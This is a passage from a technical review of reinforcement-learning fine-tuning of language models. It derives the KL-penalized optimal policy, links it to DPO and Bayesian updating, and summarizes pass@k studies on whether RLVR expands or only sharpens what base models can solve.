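To find the best policy, define

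$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Comparing two outputs removes $Z$:

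$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

An output with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward.

This seems to prove the second premise, but the premise rules out very little. If the starting policy gives every output some probability, then any other policy equals the starting policy times some set of weights. That includes a policy that has just learned a new behavior from demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact in reverse to show that any such policy is optimal for the reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. The premise limits alignment only if something limits how large the weights can be or how well training can find the outputs that should get large ones.

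### Direct preference optimization has the same target

Rafailov and colleagues derive direct preference optimization (DPO) from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. A reward gap of 1 means people choose the higher-reward output about 73 percent of the time.

Replacing each reward with its expression in terms of $\pi^*$ makes the two $\beta\log Z$ terms cancel:

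$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right).$$

DPO puts the network being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizes the likelihood of the choices people made. If the preference model is correct, the network is flexible enough, and the comparisons cover all the outputs, the result is $\pi^*$.

The coverage condition matters most here. The starting model usually generates the preference pairs, so if no pair contains a rim lift, the loss contains no information about whether people like rim lifts.

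### Tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence and the ideal tuned model as the posterior. For example, if $\beta=1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the starting model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

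The simplest reweighting is a filter. If a tenth of the texts a model generates contain curses, conditioning on no curses removes those texts and divides the probability of every other text by 0.9, so the relative probabilities of the clean texts stay the same.

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the evidence, so the update at $\beta=0.05$ is the same as making the $\beta=1$ update 20 times in a row. As in any Bayesian calculation, enough evidence can make an unlikely hypothesis nearly certain, but a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero regardless of the evidence.

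Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Tuning can fail because the target is wrong or because training doesn't reach it, and the two failures need different fixes.

### A one-in-a-million behavior

Suppose a behavior has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward 1 higher than every other behavior. Its probability at the optimum depends heavily on $\beta$.

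| $\beta$ | Weight relative to other outputs | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The change is abrupt because switching completely raises the policy's reward by at most 1 but incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$. The penalty exceeds the gain at $\beta=0.1$, where it is 1.38, but not at $\beta=0.05$, where it is 0.69. If the starting probability were exactly zero, every entry in the last column would be zero.

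Now suppose the training program draws 64 samples per prompt. The chance that at least one of them shows the behavior is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{64}\approx 0.000064,$$

or about 1 in 15,600. In all the other groups, the 64 rewards are equal, so the group-relative update from earlier is zero. The objective would give the behavior a probability of 99.8 percent, yet almost every batch leaves the policy where it was.

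A single sighting may not be enough either. Many algorithms clip their updates, which stops them raising an action's probability once it has risen by a set fraction. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common upper limit of 28 percent. If the behavior depends on a single token and each sighting raises its probability by about that much, it needs 39 sightings to climb from one in a million to one in 64. This would take roughly 71,000 groups of 64 samples, with the early sightings taking the longest.

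Preference tuning may therefore not reach the optimum of its objective, because the behaviors it finds depend on sampling. Scaling imitation data can make a behavior much less likely to be sampled while barely changing its probability at the optimum. Suppose more imitation data lowers a behavior's starting probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million. At $\beta=0.05$, its probability at the optimum falls only from over 99.99 percent to 99.8 percent, but the chance of seeing it in 64 samples falls by a factor of about 100.

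Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, because the final softmax gives every token some probability. The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it, so it can be large even when each text is very unlikely. For example, a particular 1,000-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-301}$ if each token has probability one half, but politeness can appear in countless answers.

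### Targets that are already collapsed

A policy that reached the optimum might still have lost most of its variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that common settings specify a narrow target before training starts, so a better training algorithm would only match that target more closely.

One way preference tuning narrows behavior is by turning small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a robot grasps an object by its handle and its rim equally often, and a reward model scores the two grasps 1.00 and 0.99. At $\beta=0.001$, the optimal policy uses the handle 22,026 times as often as the rim. Human disagreement can disappear in the same way. If people prefer one of two equally likely answers 73 percent of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.05$ gives that answer practically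 always.

Another cause is that equal rewards preserve the starting model's bias. If the robot initially lifts by the handle 999 times for every lift by the rim, and both score 1, the target keeps that ratio at any $\beta$. This case is common in RLVR, because every correct answer gets the same score. The target is then as narrow among correct answers as the starting model, but no narrower, so "designed to collapse" slightly overstates the problem here. If the starting model splits evenly between two correct solutions, so does the target.

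A KL penalty can keep every action's probability above zero while letting some become negligibly small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every action some probability, the KL-penalized optimum does too. The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because it doesn't limit how small those probabilities can get. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that a reward gap of 1 at $\beta=0.001$ multiplies the odds of the higher-reward action over the other by about $2\times10^{434}$.

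GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that good outputs end up equally likely. By the odds formula, outputs $a$ and $b$ have the same probability at the optimum when

$$r(a)-r(b)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(b)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

For the robot that starts at 999 to 1, the rim lift needs a bonus of $6.9\beta$, which is only 0.0069 at $\beta=0.001$. The method picks a good output to which the starting model assigns high probability and uses it to set the bonus for less likely good outputs. It improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. But the program can give the bonus only to a rim lift that the robot has produced, so the method improves the target more directly than it improves discovery.

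### Changing or dropping the penalty

The rule that zero stays zero comes from the order of the two policies in the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyze the reverse order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, and find that it leads to a different target. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the one-in-a-million example, this optimum gives the rare behavior about 90 percent at $\beta=0.1$, instead of 2.2 percent. It would give the behavior the same 90 percent even from a starting probability of zero, because this penalty charges for abandoning old outputs and not for adding new ones. The policy would still have to find the behavior somehow, and equally rewarded outputs that start above zero would still keep their old ratio.

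Many reinforcement learning recipes have no KL penalty. The training target then no longer depends on the starting model, and any policy that always produces a highest-reward output is optimal. Korbak and colleagues point out that this favors collapse even with perfect exploration, since any probability on the second-best output lowers the average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correcting this by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Training then targets a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely whatever their starting ratio.

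Without a penalty, the starting model still matters because training begins there. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* studies training in rounds, with a KL penalty that ties each new policy to the latest one instead of the base model. If every round found its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the inverse of $\beta$ in each round. With $\eta=1$, the one-in-a-million behavior would reach 2.2 percent after ten rounds and 99.8 percent after twenty, as in the table. Many small steps can therefore produce very large weights, although they still cannot lift an output from zero.

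Real training doesn't follow this formula closely. Jia and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics under three combinations of reward scale and $\beta$. The ideal targets multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^{200}$, $e^{2{,}000}$ and $e^{5{,}000}$. All three targets amount to answering correctly whenever the model can, yet the runs differed. The runs with larger exponents leveled off earlier, and the run with the smallest exponent finished with lower accuracy. The targets are too similar in effect to explain these differences, so they came from how training moved toward the targets.

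### Losing a behavior that was there

Ordinary gradient training can make the best behavior rarer, which never happens under the formula. Suppose a robot lifts by the rim in 10 percent of its attempts, for a reward of 1, and by the body in 40 percent, for a reward of 0.9. The other half are 50 different clumsy lifts, each with probability 1 percent and reward 0. The average reward $J$ is 0.46.

With a softmax over a table of action scores, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\,\pi(y)(r(y)-J)$ to each action's score. The rim lift's score rises by $0.054\alpha$, but the body lift's rises by $0.176\alpha$ because the robot uses it more. After the softmax normalizes the scores, the log-probability of a rim lift, the best grip, is about $0.02\alpha$ lower, even though average reward has risen.

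*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that this effect can become extreme by constructing a case in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training first makes that response exponentially rare, then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty toward the base model. Drawing a handful of responses from the base model and keeping the best one would usually have found it.

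Keeping the policy close to its most recent version instead of the base model avoids the problem in theory. If training solves each round accurately enough, every later policy gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model did on most prompts.

### Raising outputs that training never sampled

The formula treats every output separately, but a neural network computes them all with the same weights. Petrenko and colleagues' analysis of how entropy changes during training includes the products through which one update affects other outputs. Let $u(a)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to the network's weights. A small update of size $\alpha$ on a sampled output $a$ with advantage $A$ changes the log-probability of another output $b$ by approximately

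$$\alpha\,A\;u(a)^{\top}u(b).$$

When this product is positive for rim lifts on bowls and rim lifts on mugs, rewarding the first makes the second more likely.

Raising the probability of a rim lift on a mug from one in a million to one in 64 requires adding 9.7 to its log-probability. If each rewarded bowl lift added 0.1, about 97 of them would be enough. Rewarding rim lifts on mugs directly would initially take about a million samples for each one. But if the product is negative, rewarding one behavior suppresses the other.

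This is the clearest theoretical exception to the third premise, that tuning cannot teach what the policy never samples. It applies only when the policy samples a related behavior, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which behaviors are related in a given network.

### Exploring from a base model

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how the number of rewards needed for learning depends on the right answer's starting probability. Its model is linear in fixed features, and each prompt has one correct answer. When the reward depends only on whether the whole answer is right, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now that starting probability. If the right answer starts out no likelier than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the answer's length.

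Feedback on each step can help a model learn correct answers that it would almost never produce at first. Suppose an answer has six steps, each with ten equally likely options and one correct choice. Guessing the whole answer takes about a million attempts on average, but if a checker approves or rejects each step, finding all six takes about 60. In the researchers' experiments, answers that started with a probability near zero stayed there when only the final result earned a reward, but became more likely with step-by-step rewards. The checker has to be able to recognize a good first step.

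The number of judgments and the number of samples are separate costs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the base model's coverage limits them differently. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between an output's probability under the optimum and under the starting model:

$$C=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

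In the one-in-a-million example at $\beta=0.05$, $C$ is about 998,000.

If the reward depends in a simple way on known features of the outputs, an algorithm can get by with few judgments even when $C$ is large, because ratings of some outputs reveal the value of others. But unless the algorithm rates a large share of all possible outputs, the number of samples must in the worst case grow with $C$, up to a ceiling set by $\beta$. The proof uses a case with one good response that the base model rarely produces. To find it, an algorithm can either search blindly through settings of the weights, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or draw about $C$ samples from the base model.

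Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to these limits. It draws many outputs from the base model but requests ratings only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already rated. The number of ratings therefore doesn't depend on $C$, though the amount of sampling does. This could help a robot's owner, since a policy can propose a million movements in software without carrying them out. However, the final policy takes a lot of computation to use, because it may need about $C$ samples from the base model for each answer.

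In general, changes to the training objective cannot replace this extra sampling. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard computational hardness assumption, that no method that explores only with ordinary policies from its model class can keep both the number of ratings and the running time manageable. Like the lower bound on samples, this is a worst-case result, and their algorithm works only for models that are linear in fixed features.

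Coverage can be much better at each step than over a complete response. If the optimum gives each of 20 steps twice the probability that the base model does, the complete response is about a million times less likely under the base model than under the optimum. For this situation, Foster and colleagues provide another algorithm, and the computation it needs depends on the per-step factor of 2 instead of the factor of a million. The algorithm must be able to return to partial responses and continue them in different ways, and the optimum must have a simple step-by-step form.

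### Adding examples from outside

Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model toward the distribution of its training examples, and a behavior's starting probability has little effect on how much each example changes the model. In a softmax model with a separate score for each behavior, one demonstration of a behavior with probability $p$ raises its score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, which is nearly 1 for a rare behavior. On the same scale, a reinforcement learning sample raises the score by only about $p$ on average, because most samples don't contain the behavior. If the behavior's probability is one in a million, one demonstration raises its score about as much as a million reinforcement learning samples.

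Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find the same contrast. Their bound for training on correct answers has no term for how likely the model was to produce those answers before training.

Preference tuning can also bring in outside examples. When the preference pairs come from another model or from people, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the starting model to imitate the preferred answers, then applying DPO. The imitation step can teach a behavior that the original model would almost never have sampled.

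## Whether reinforcement learning only elicits what the base model can do

The third premise of the narrowing argument is that tuning cannot teach a model behavior it never samples. Most tests of this premise use language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can easily check thousands of their answers. Researchers sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each test problem from the model as it was before RLVR. If this earlier model never solves a problem that the trained model solves, training may have added something new. Training may only have made a rare success common if the earlier model occasionally solves the problem.

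These tests don't match the premise exactly. Finding a solution among 1,000 base-model samples shows that it was in the base model's effective support, but not that RLVR ever sampled it during training, when it usually draws only 8 or 16 answers per problem at each step. The test problems are also usually absent from the training set, so any improvement on them has to come from training on other problems.

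### Sampling the base model up to 1,024 times

The best-known test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students. The tests of coding and of reasoning about pictures started from models that had already received some post-training.

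Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could generate up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the math benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and another small contest set.

The trained models did better with one answer per problem, by nearly 30 percent in one comparison. As the number of answers per problem, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percent at $k=128$. The base models also overtook the trained ones in the coding and picture tests.

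The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of coding problems, the trained model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model did not.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without reasoning. Of the rarely solved problems that remained, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These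 samples are small, but lucky guesses probably don't explain why the curves cross.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The table shows results for one algorithm. The researchers also tried five others, three of which left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's. On an easier benchmark, all six did. RLVR therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, and the size of any reduction depends partly on when training stops.

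Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large $k$.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence is that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as the likelier of its own answers. But they checked this on only two problems, too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths.

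By contrast, they found that a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve. The theory in the previous section would predict this, since the examples came from outside the model.

### Counting the problems lost and gained

In the latest version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem and sampled many more answers. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each math problem, and up to 16,384 for some logic puzzles. The table includes two versions of ProRL, a model that NVIDIA trained with RL for much longer than usual. The OLMo-2 comparison covers only math, with 256 answers per problem.

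| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, though the two largest lost very few. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts may solve it in one test but not in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

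RL's effect varied across similar logic puzzles. On one graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them, so RL had only made success more reliable. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-coloring problem, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three results are the study's best evidence that RL expanded what the model could do.

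The kind of training mattered more than the choice of problems. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the RL copy solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, the RL copy solved 40.8 percent of problems with one attempt and the fine-tuned copy solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the RL copy solved 55.2 percent and the fine-tuned copy solved 66.9 percent. Supervised fine-tuning requires written solutions, so it gave the model information that RL did not.

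### New successes behind a falling total

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 math problems and drew 256 answers to each of 976 test problems at several checkpoints. The base model solved 711 of the test problems. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems the base model had missed, but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

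To judge how much of this was luck, suppose a model gets a problem wrong 256 times before training and then right $c$ times in 256 attempts afterward. If its success rate had not changed, the probability that all $c$ successes would fall in the second batch is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}.$$

This probability is one half for a single success, about 3 percent for five and less than 0.1 percent for ten. Of the 38 gains, 21 had only one correct answer, three had at least five and one had at least ten. Of the 152 losses, the base model had solved 32 at least five times. The evidence is therefore much stronger for real losses than for real gains.

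The model also solved 134 of the 265 problems at one or more of six checkpoints, though it often failed them again later. But a model whose success rate stayed at 1 in 256 attempts would solve a problem at any given checkpoint about 63 percent of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame the losses on too much practice with problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight training answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

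$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1.$$

Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and they keep moving probability toward the solutions the model samples most. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

The researchers then updated the model only on problems for which all eight of its training answers were wrong. The group-relative update described earlier would be zero on these problems, so they used a version of RL that still lowers the probability of each wrong answer. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested, which is surprising because none of the updates included a correct answer.

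For example, suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 0.1 percent of the time. If training cuts that wrong answer to 20 percent and the other answers gain in proportion, the right answer rises to 0.2 percent. Pass@256 then rises from about 23 percent to about 40 percent, even though training never sampled the right answer.

This is an exception to the third premise as literally stated, but the method cannot target the right answer. It also raises the probability of other wrong answers, and it works only if the right one already has some probability. Many of these problems were also easier than they looked. If a model's pass@256 on a problem is 99 percent, eight attempts still have an 87 percent chance of all being wrong.

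A refined version of the method also trains on problems with a few successes. If $m$ of $n$ answers are correct, it weights the problem by the expected benefit to pass@$k$ of a small increase in the success rate $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\right].$$

The average is over the values of $p$ that are plausible given $m$ successes, starting from a uniform prior. With $n=8$ and $k=16$, a problem with no successes gets about three times the weight of a problem with one success, and the method skips problems with four or more successes.

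This version raised pass@1 on four benchmarks without lowering pass@256 on any of them. The largest gain in pass@256 was on AIME 2025, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, which is three more problems out of 30. The researchers ran each method only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model, but their results suggest that much of the lost coverage comes from how developers usually run RLVR and could be avoided.

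### Training for longer

Another objection is that earlier studies often ended after a few hundred training steps, before the models could fully explore. ProRL's developers made this argument, according to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's approach to long training in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained it on about 136,000 tasks in math, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs. When progress stalled or scores fell, they reset the reference policy in the KL penalty to a recent copy of the model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back toward its starting point.

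Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in math, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from correct formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the required tags. The trained model often made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing skills or background knowledge and suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning examples first. This is close to conceding the third premise for those puzzles.

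They do not compare the two models at large $k$, so their results can't distinguish sharpening from expansion. The counts in *The Invisible Leash* are more useful for that. Of the 48 problems that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside math. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the first version solved 83.3 percent, while the model it started from solved 93.3 percent. Long training seems to have added some solutions, mostly outside math, but lost more elsewhere.

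Yao and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that narrowing and expansion are two stages of the same process. Their analysis uses essentially the same update as the robot example in the previous section, which changes an action's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem begin with a familiar first step that leads to the right answer half the time. One attempt in 1,000 begins with a better step that always leads to the right answer, and the rest begin with steps that never do. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.251. Training reinforces each step in proportion to how often the model tries it, multiplied by how far its success rate exceeds that average. This product is about 0.12 for the familiar step and 0.0007 for the better one, so at first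 training mostly reinforces the familiar step.

Now suppose the familiar step makes up 99.8 percent of attempts, the better step is still at 0.1 percent, and the useless steps have fallen to 0.1 percent. The average reward is 0.5, so the familiar step no longer gets any push, while the better step still gets 0.0005. From then on, the better step becomes more common.

This requires the better step to survive the first stage, appear in later samples, and differ in reward from the alternatives. RLVR gives any two complete correct answers the same reward, so the second stage can favor a first step that succeeds more often, but it gives no extra reward for recovering a different correct solution that the model has lost.

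The experiments mainly compare training methods, so they don't show a single long run going from narrowing to expansion. They also sample the base model only 256 times per problem. With that many samples, standard RLVR beat the base model on AIME 2024, 73.3 to 66.7 percent, and tied with it on AIME 2025. It trailed on MMLU-Pro, 90.6 to 100 percent, but that exam is multiple choice, and 256 varied guesses are enough to get almost any question right.

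The strongest result came from a variant that learns only from answers scoring below their group's average. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 66.7 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for both the base model and standard RLVR. Like the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, this suggests that penalizing mistakes preserves a model's range better than rewarding the solutions it already produces most often.

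### Mazes that the starting model never solved

Mathematics and coding may be poor tests of whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, because pretraining data contain so much of both. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (November 2025), Shen, Zhi and colleagues used mazes instead. They showed a picture of a maze to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, and asked it to list the moves from start to goal. They then trained it by RLVR on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five steps and two turns.

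Before training, the model solved no test mazes with at least five steps or at least two turns, even with 512 attempts at each. A follow-up with 1,024 attempts gave consistent results. After training, it solved about 10 percent of the two-turn mazes. It also solved some with six or seven steps, longer than any in its training set, but none with eight or more.

The reward explains how the model could learn tasks at which it had always failed. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for the number of correct moves before the first mistake, rather than rewarding only complete solutions. The model therefore had to sample a correct first move, but it never had to find a whole path by chance. The theory in the previous section supports this kind of step-by-step feedback.

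These mazes are the clearest case of expansion in the studies here, though the new ability may be modest. A random guesser who knew that a path had five steps would have about a 63 percent chance of finding it within $4^5=1{,}024$ attempts. The starting model did worse, possibly because of a basic problem such as misreading the walls or listing too few moves. RL may have fixed that problem without teaching the model much about planning. However, the trained model also improved on street and transit maps that it had not trained on, so it probably learned more than how to format a maze answer.

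### Where the gains in accuracy come from

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL, when it always chose its most likely token, and right afterward. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

On these problems, RL raised the probability of correct answers that the base model could already produce. But the base model was already right in 23.5 percent of single attempts, so harder problems would be a stronger test of the third premise.

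Du and colleagues also examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Short RL training mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and markers around answers. The researchers then added those features to the original model's activity as it wrote, without any RL. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the 17.5 percent after RL. The share that were correct regardless of format changed much less.

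Longer training improved accuracy as well as formatting. After 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. These figures appear to come from the instruction-tuned model, whereas the researchers drew the 64 samples from the math model, so we don't know whether the starting model could already produce the additional correct answers.

Accuracy can also rise because a model finishes more of its answers within the token limit, since answers that run past it count as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change in scores.

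Yang then selected problems on which the RL models had done better at the lower limit. On these problems, the RL models scored 68 percent and the starting models scored 44 percent. When the limit was raised to about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80 percent. Where the limit already left enough room to finish, the RL models improved mainly by answering correctly more often on problems that both could solve.

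Yang calls any further gain "reach." Let $U$ be the problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, and $U'$ the problems that the RL model finished and got wrong in all eight. With $n$ problems in total and success rates $s_{\text{RL}}$ and $s_0$ for the two models,

$$\text{reach}=\frac1n\left(\sum_{q\in U}s_{\text{RL}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}s_0(q)\right).$$

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and math problems. With only eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time will still fail every attempt about 6 percent of the time, so the first sum is likely to include problems that the starting model could solve. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only 3.5 percent were confirmed as new successes. However, the formula subtracts losses from gains,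 so a reach near zero doesn't rule out some new successes.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, supplying each problem's physical setup in various ways. The model's success rate on a problem rose only after the model had sampled a correct answer to it, as the third premise predicts. Supplying the setup did not clearly help the model on new problems.

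If RL only sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give the same gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with a sampling method that aims to give each answer a probability proportional to $p^4$, where $p$ is its probability under the base model. The sampling method raised accuracy by 2.35 percentage points on an easier math benchmark, while RL raised it by about 13. On AIME problems, the sampling method gave no consistent improvement. It also produced more repetitive and unfinished answers, so it may have fallen short partly because it approximated the sharper distribution poorly.

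A different intervention nearly matched RL. The researchers let the base model write each answer but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4 percent of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0 percent, the base model with these substitutions scored 18.4 percent, and the RL model scored 19.3 percent. Just making the base model begin with "Alright," the RL model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent.

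RL can make a large difference by changing only a few tokens. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4 percent is about 250 token choices. If the base model had a 50 percent chance of making each of those choices, it would make all 250 about once in $10^{75}$ answers. Its real chance of reaching the right answer is far better, because many other sequences of choices would also lead there. Still, the number of changed tokens does not measure how likely the base model was to find the solution.

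With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of problems and the RL model solved 61.4 percent. It seems possible to keep most of RL's useful decisions while losing less variety, although this method has to run both models at every token.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

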